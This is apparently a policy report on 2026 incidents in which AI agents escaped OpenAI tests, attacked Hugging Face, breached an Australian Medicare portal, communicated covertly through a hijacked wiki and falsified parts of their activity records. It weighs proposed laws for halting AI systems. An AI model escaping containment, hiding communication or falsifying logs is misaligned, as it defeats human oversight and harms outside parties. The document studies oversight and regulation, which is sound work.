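Containment came on 20 July, 55 days after the first sighting in May. Almost none of that time was authority interval, because OpenAI owned the models, the servers and the test, and it acted on the day it made the connection. The warnings had reached people who could understand them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the message board was. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for the advice on 27 June, because staff had worked out that agents were using a server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and they still let the run continue.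 Their choice resembles the NASA manager's waivers for the shuttle's boosters more than the position of the engineers who could not stop the launch.

A halt on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents used a different flaw in July. But it would have given senior staff a reason to ask what was going on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

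No regulator is known to have heard about any of this before the attack, so stronger powers to stop a deployment would not have helped unless someone also had to report it. If OpenAI had been required to report the 5 July takeover of its server, the report would have been due on 8 July under New York's 72-hour limit, three days before the attack began, or on 20 July under California's 15-day limit, a week after it ended. But neither law clearly covers a break-in to a company's own server that hurts nobody.

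### What governments learned, and when

Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. LawAI explains that only the fourth kind could apply to the attack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

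METR's report makes the fourth category more plausible than it looked at the hearing. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the activity records it evaluated, though only on a small scale. They did this during a hacking test that wasn't designed to make them deceive OpenAI. Someone would still have to show that the deception raised the risk of catastrophe. METR published this evidence 16 days after Snow spoke, and had it only because OpenAI had given outsiders access. A threshold that depends on a model's deception is hard to apply while the developer holds the records that would reveal it.

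The state had other ways to act. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, and he already had a binding agreement with OpenAI from its 2025 restructuring that required security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety of each model. The committee also oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident, as OpenAI (2026) announced in July. The committee can delay a model's release, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In November Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, CalMatters reported.

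The European Commission heard about the attack sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed it by 31 July, according to The Financial Express, two days before its enforcement powers began. Its record on other incidents is patchier:

- In May, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before the company has to file one.
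- OpenAI's agents spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI did report this to the Commission, which would not say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

The code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It covers security breaches and serious harm, and the wiki incident does not clearly fit either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out.

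Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information.

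Four months is a short time for a regulator to learn to use a new law, and by August OpenAI had shut down the model that led the attack. The slow start matters more for the next incident, because the Commission has not yet shown whether it thinks it can act on an accident in testing.

In the United States, the public has depended largely on companies' goodwill to learn when AI agents go rogue. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. OpenAI then adopted its own disclosure framework and published six incidents under it that month, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). It disclosed four more in October. OpenAI rated two of those "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue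 AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), one of OpenAI's agents hacked into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it had already failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

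Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. In Australian time, the steps were:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI identifies the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI tells the government | To 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency reads the email | To 11 September | About 36 hours |
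| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | To 15 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and test runs, so the size of the search explains some of the first delay. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because by 12 August the company knew that a government website had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on its server. Anyone else could have been using that flaw too. An email that day would probably have got it fixed about four weeks sooner.

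OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for security tips from the public, and Services Australia, the agency responsible, found it in a daily sweep. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Even so, less than six of the total 88 days passed between the government receiving the email and taking the portal offline.

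The government shut down its own website, but it had no comparable control over OpenAI's agent, which had finished its work months before. OpenAI also held the evidence of what the agent had done. After staff saw news reports that OpenAI had disclosed six other incidents, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask the company not to publicise this one unless both sides agreed.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

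METR's investigators were in a position similar to that of Second Sight, the accountants whom the Post Office hired and then dismissed. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited the inquiry to events from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR could describe the scope and terms of its work. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

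METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected its judgement calls on drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. At a California Senate hearing in October, METR staff member Rif Saurous said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, CalMatters reported.

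Despite the pressure, the report could still harm OpenAI, and the company gave the investigators more than 1,000 unredacted records and invited them back twice to fill gaps. METR's findings about the agents are therefore fairly strong evidence, but they include little about the managers. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when. According to METR's later recommendations in The Decoder, a full inquiry would need the right to interview staff, run the models and see complete records. American air crash investigators have comparable access by law, though they too can only make recommendations.

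An embedded evaluator, with continuing access inside a company, could see warnings like the one on 27 June as they arrive. In September Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. That should make detection faster. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also narrow or end their access, and an evaluator who sees a dangerous test still has to persuade the company to stop it.

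Government testers also depend on companies to submit their models. Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the well-regarded UK AI Security Institute before release, which Mondaq called a first for a major model. Anthropic broke no law, because British testing is voluntary. The institute can therefore lose its chance to detect a problem whenever a company finds the test inconvenient. Anthropic's decision does not show that the model was dangerous or that the company had done no testing of its own.

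### Companies that stopped themselves

The companies have also halted their own work without being ordered to. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training for its latest models, Axios reported. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

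These stops are strong evidence that AI companies sometimes act before anyone forces them to. The best example is the model OpenAI shelved before customers could use it. A company can also act faster than a regulator, because it needs no hearing and already has the logs.

Most of the other pauses came after an agent had caused trouble. A company also weighs a stop differently from the people outside it, because it bears nearly all the burden of a pause, while Hugging Face and Services Australia bore part of the harm from the tests. The company decides when to start again. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server, without needing anyone outside the company to approve the repair. By contrast, after the FAA grounded the Boeing 787, airlines could not fly it again until the agency had approved a fix.

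### Powers or resources

In February 2026, representatives of Britain's equality, data protection and communications regulators told a joint parliamentary committee that their main constraint was money and staff. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, the equality regulator's budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said it would do a great deal more with better funding. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares in September that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the resources, expertise and political backing to act immediately.

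Both are credible about the laws they know. If an employer uses software that discriminates against applicants, the UK's Equality Act already applies, and more investigators would find more cases. The Commission can demand access to a model, but it needs people who can test one. But the British regulators spoke months before the break-ins, and mostly about discrimination and other rights. None of the three can refuse or approve a new AI product in advance. A larger budget would not have given the AI Security Institute the right to test Claude Mythos 5.1.

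## Proposed powers to stop AI systems, tested against the cases

Since July 2026, members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have proposed laws that would let a government halt an AI model. None was in force in early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that federal legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats take control of Congress in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a new law will probably need some Republican support.

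### The main proposals

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI "kill switch" in 2024. After the summer's break-ins, he told state agencies to return to the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News) describes the resulting recommendations, which came out in November. State officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed.

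According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain the system itself. The recommendations would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. State-licensed auditors would test models, and Random Lengths News adds that the testing would cover training, development and release. The legislature would have to pass a law before any of this took effect.

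The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is a federal bill that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

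- The model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The model conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

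None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A company would have 15 days to report an incident. After an order, it would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day.

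Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill with a much narrower power. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators registered with the department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind.

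The SAFE AI Act is still an outline, which two Democrats and a Republican released on 19 November, and the sponsors are taking advice on the text. It would allow the government to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not name the official who would decide or describe an appeal process.

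On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a complete pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow development. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives the main terms. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and embedded evaluators would have the same access as employees. The government could block training or use when a model's abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.

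| | California | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill | SAFE AI Act outline | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who detects | Companies, licensed auditors | Companies | Companies, registered evaluators | Companies, outside reviewers | Companies, testers, embedded evaluators |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophe, or serious risk of losing control | An incident that has already occurred | Near-term risk above a high harm threshold | Serious and immediate danger | Abilities above a limit without matching safeguards |
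| Burden of proof | On the state | On Homeland Security | On Commerce, in court | Not stated | Apparently on the company, once it passes a limit |
| Who decides | State officials | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge | Not stated | The government, agency not settled |
| During an appeal | Order stands unless a court suspends it | Order stands while the Secretary reconsiders | No halt until the judge orders one | Not stated | Not stated |
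| Events covered | Testing rules cover all stages, scope of the stop order less clear | Incidents outside structured testing | Release or use, for three named dangers | Frontier models, stages not stated | Training, internal use and release |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rival House bill, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Rep. Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework without a bill, would require federal approval before a high-risk system's release. The developer would have to demonstrate the system's safety in isolated government facilities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

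### When each would have reached the Hugging Face attack

On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. Agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI connected them to the attack on 20 July. If the proposals had already been law, the deadline for reporting to the government would have depended on which of these events counted as an incident.

| Proposal | If the server takeover counted | If only the attack counted |
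|---|---|---|
| California (48 hours) | 7 July | 22 July |
| Anthropic's draft bill (72 hours, for evaluators) | 8 July | 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (15 days) | 20 July | 4 August |

The Kill Switch Act might not have required a report of the incident, because the bill exempts structured testing. OpenAI said that the incident "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode qualified. The copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so the drafters probably weren't thinking of agents escaping from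 tests.

The bill covers companies that make a large model available to others. OpenAI would probably qualify because it sells access to large models, but it is less certain that an order could apply to the most damaging model, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

California's plan does best on these dates because officials would have received a report four days before the attack. They would still have had to act quickly. Services Australia needed about four days to confirm the flaw in its Medicare portal and take the site offline. With the same delay, California would have issued its order on 11 July, the day the attack began. OpenAI had also shut down the compromised server on its own, so the state could hardly have said on 5 July that the company refused to contain its agents. The argument for intervening would have been stronger on 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking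 tests.

For Anthropic's draft to have worked, an evaluator would have had to learn of the takeover on 5 July and recognise it as an imminent risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and Commerce would then have had to convince a judge within about three days. That seems very unlikely. Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents the companies have disclosed caused harm on that scale. The bill requires only a risk of such harm, but a judge would probably want more evidence than a hijacked server inside the company.

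The SAFE AI Act outline is too general to test against the dates of the case. Amodei's outline could have worked earliest, because an embedded evaluator might have seen the agents' message board on 26 May, 46 days before the attack. The evaluator would still have needed to report it to someone with authority. The proposed waiting period would probably not have helped, because Anthropic's own 14-day version exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a test of a model's hacking ability is safety work.

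All the early dates assume that OpenAI's staff would have recognised something to report. Staff who advised on 27 June that a suspicious test need not stop would have been unlikely to report it to a regulator. A reporting rule would be more useful if it were triggered by a plain fact, such as any internet connection from a test that should have none.

Mandatory reports can also distort what companies do. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* supports them in the FRONTIER Act but notes that a company can reduce its reports by training a model not to escape or by ending up with one that tries only when nobody is watching. The drop in incidents would look the same from outside.

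### Failures the proposals would repeat or avoid

The Kill Switch Act and California's plan avoid the problem at the Upper Big Branch mine, where appeals could hold off the toughest sanction. Under both, a company must obey an order before contesting it, unless a court intervenes.

Anthropic's draft would have the regulator ask a judge to stop an AI system. American mine inspectors had the same option but did not use it until after the explosion. Courts can act quickly. A federal judge ordered the FAA to ground the DC-10 eleven days after the 1979 Chicago crash. The draft's harm threshold is a greater obstacle than court delay. It would have allowed a regulator to ground the Boeing 787, since one crash could have killed more than 50 people. But it would probably have excluded the Therac-25 and the Cruise taxi, which together harmed seven people. Regulators learned from those small accidents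 that the products were unsafe, and an AI regulator will probably have to learn the same way.

The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model and override some state laws on auditing and incident reports. Congress did something similar to derivatives regulators in 2000, when it removed a power before anyone had seen what the market would need. Amodei's outline, published later the same month, would instead have federal law set a minimum that states can exceed, InfoCom reports. The FRONTIER Act has moved in the same direction. Its section 9(b) would block state rules on audits and incident reporting, but a revised outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

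None of the proposals does much about regulators who have a power and don't use it. The Kill Switch Act allows the Secretary to issue an order but doesn't require it. Congress must receive a report on the incident and the reasons for any order, but the bill requires no explanation if the Secretary reads an alarming report and does nothing. This gives an official worried about criticism a small extra reason to wait, and the FAA and the Federal Reserve waited too long even without that incentive. An easy amendment would require a written reason whether or not the Secretary issues an order.

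The Kill Switch Act handles evidence better than it first appears to. The Secretary could demand documents and testimony, and a company under an order would have to preserve the model and its activity records. Subpostmasters spent years trying to get such records from the Post Office. But the bill exempts the nonpublic information in incident reports from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy makes sense when a report describes a security flaw, but it may leave other companies unaware of a fault they share, as hospitals with a Therac-25 were. The bill requires a warning to users only after the Secretary has issued an order.

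#### Who pays the auditors

California's advisers suggested that the state, instead of the companies, might assign auditors their work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published supporting evidence in 2013 from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

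The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of how auditors were assigned. The auditors also measured known pollutants against fixed limits, and others could repeat their measurements. AI evaluators have few agreed limits, and a second test of the same model can give a different result. The finding about who pays should therefore apply to AI better than the finding about repeat checks, because repeat checks depend on an agreed way to measure.

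Merlin Stein and colleagues compared auditing in nine regulated settings in a 2024 paper, *Public vs Private Bodies*, to decide who should test advanced AI. They recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests and leave more routine audits to supervised private firms. They thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff. The comparison depends on judging which features of other industries resemble AI, and it can't show how many accidents each arrangement prevented. It does suggest that California's licensed auditors would need a capable public body to supervise them.

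#### What happens when time runs out

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework for compulsory federal testing in which the testers could not block a release. If the testers missed a deadline, the company could go ahead. The 1938 drug law also let companies go ahead after a missed deadline, though Frances Kelsey could restart the clock on thalidomide. Amodei's proposed waiting period partly addresses this problem because, according to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend it. The agency would still need enough staff to find a reason for an extension before the period ended.

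Jayapal's framework would remove the deadline problem, because a high-risk system could not go on sale without approval. It would also have the drawbacks of drug regulation, including delays to useful products. It would not have covered the Hugging Face attack unless it controlled the tests that companies run before applying for approval.

### Objections to emergency powers

#### Vague triggers and political misuse

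The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control, read literally, covers a coding assistant that tidies files it wasn't asked to touch, because that part of the bill sets no minimum harm. The SAFE AI Act outline refers to "serious and immediate danger", which is undefined and could mean almost anything. A company can't plan around such terms, and an official who dislikes the company can stretch them. But precise terms can miss real failures. American bank regulators had to act when a bank's capital fell to exact levels, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before its capital had fallen that far. A broad duty to report and a narrower power to stop AI systems would reduce both problems.

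According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it off. The Wirecard case supports his objection, because BaFin used its powers against the company's critics and ESMA endorsed its ban on short selling. American officials also have political interests in AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump directly lobbied Nvidia's board in November to bring back its chief executive.

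A court is a better safeguard against misuse of a stop power than a second regulator, because it can make the government produce its evidence. But officials can also misuse the power by sparing a company they favour. The FAA did something similar when it settled the DC-10 door problem informally with the manufacturer. A spared company has no reason to take the government to court. If officials published their reasons, outsiders could more easily challenge favouritism as well as persecution.

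#### Speech and due process

American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop people from publishing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In a 2025 case involving the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, so the law is unsettled. An order against posting a model's files online would face a more serious speech objection than an order to stop agents from breaking into another company's computers, which hacking laws already forbid.

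Due process should be easier to satisfy. The Supreme Court has already allowed the government to halt surface mining before a hearing, under a law that let operators get an answer within five days. The Kill Switch Act also sets a five-day limit, but it treats silence as a refusal, so a company might reach the appeals court without seeing any reasons. Requiring an actual decision would make the bill fairer without delaying the stop.

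#### People who depend on the system

Stopping an AI system can affect more people than the government intends. The export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time, Roll Call reported. A hospital or business that relied on the model would have lost it without warning.

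The cost of a halt depends greatly on what is stopped. Suppose a halt would prevent $30 million of harm if the danger is real. Pausing an internal test for a week might cost $600,000, so a 2% chance of real danger would justify it. Withdrawing a popular model from customers for a week might cost $60 million, which would not be worthwhile even if the danger were certain. The Kill Switch Act exempts tests, which excludes some of the cheapest halts.

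The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because testers try to provoke bad behaviour and companies might test less if every success counted as an incident. The bill could exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The bill already directs regulators to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a different way to protect customers during a temporary pause. Companies would have to devote all their computing power to serving outside users, which would halt work on new models and leave existing products online.

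#### Competition with China and between states

Trump has argued that strict rules could let China catch up, according to InfoCom. Amodei's response is to combine domestic rules with tighter controls on chip exports, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The objection is stronger against some proposals than others. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months. If the lead is six months, the 18-day stop in June used up a tenth of it for one company. A wait of 60 to 90 days would equal a third to a half of the lead, but it would delay only the use of a model to build others, and the company could still sell the model.

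Opponents of derivatives rules similarly warned in 1998 that business would move to London. Such warnings are hard to disprove in advance and give every country a reason to do nothing. They can still be partly right, as American caution did cause the drug lag. A short stop after a specific incident risks much less than a general delay, so competition is a weak argument against emergency powers, though a stronger one against long compulsory waits.

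Companies also object to facing different rules in each state. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that conflicting requirements burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The Kill Switch Act would largely spare small businesses, because it covers companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue. But if several authorities had the power to stop a system, they could give conflicting orders, or each could wait for another to act, as Wirecard's supervisors did.

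Some critics think these proposals are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Rep. Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. The historical cases can't settle that argument, because none of them involved a product whose first failure might be impossible to reverse. If such a product is likely, the Kill Switch Act is a poor plan, because it allows action only after an incident.

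### How far AI resembles aircraft and medicines

In June, Amodei compared AI with cars, aviation and pharmaceuticals, which are useful but subject to binding safety rules (Quartz, 2026). The comparison shows that an industry can thrive under such rules, but it is a less reliable guide to how a power to stop AI systems should work.

AI products change much faster than safety rules. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while OSHA has taken more than seven years on average to issue one safety standard. Fixed thresholds will therefore become outdated quickly. The Kill Switch Act covers models that need more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. If prices halve, a model that costs $120 million to train today would cost $60 million and fall outside the law, though it would be no less dangerous. To allow for this,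 the bill requires the government to update its definitions every year, while Jayapal's charters would last ten years.

A company can also switch off software faster than airlines can land a fleet, so the last part of the delay, between an order and its effect, almost disappears. But harm can happen just as fast. Knight Capital's losses built up in 45 minutes, and the attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. A government order would usually arrive too late to stop events like these, but it suits a danger that continues for weeks, such as a company's repeated use of a test environment that leaks. Stopping an attack in progress requires automatic limits inside the company.

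Acting quickly does not help once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, draws on how cybersecurity teams handle incidents and proposes a range of responses to dangerous models, from restricting individual users to a full shutdown. The paper offers a framework but does not test how well the responses work. It also excludes models with published weights, because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

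The Kill Switch Act has a similar limit. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means, and an order to such a company would not affect copies elsewhere. A model with published weights can be stopped effectively only before release. The FDA faced a similar problem with the thalidomide tablets that doctors already had.

Causes are harder to establish, too. Once AECL's engineers could reproduce the typing fault in the Therac-25, they could find the line of code responsible. Engineers usually can't trace an AI agent's decision to one line, and a model may behave differently when it is under test. If a company had to explain exactly why its agents escaped before it could resume, it might never resume. The FAA didn't know why the Boeing 787's batteries had failed, but it let the plane fly again after Boeing built a case that could contain a battery fire.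 Regulators could likewise require an AI company to show that its test environment can contain an agent that is trying to get out. The Kill Switch Act sets no test for lifting an order, and California's recommendations say only that officials should lift an order when the danger has passed.
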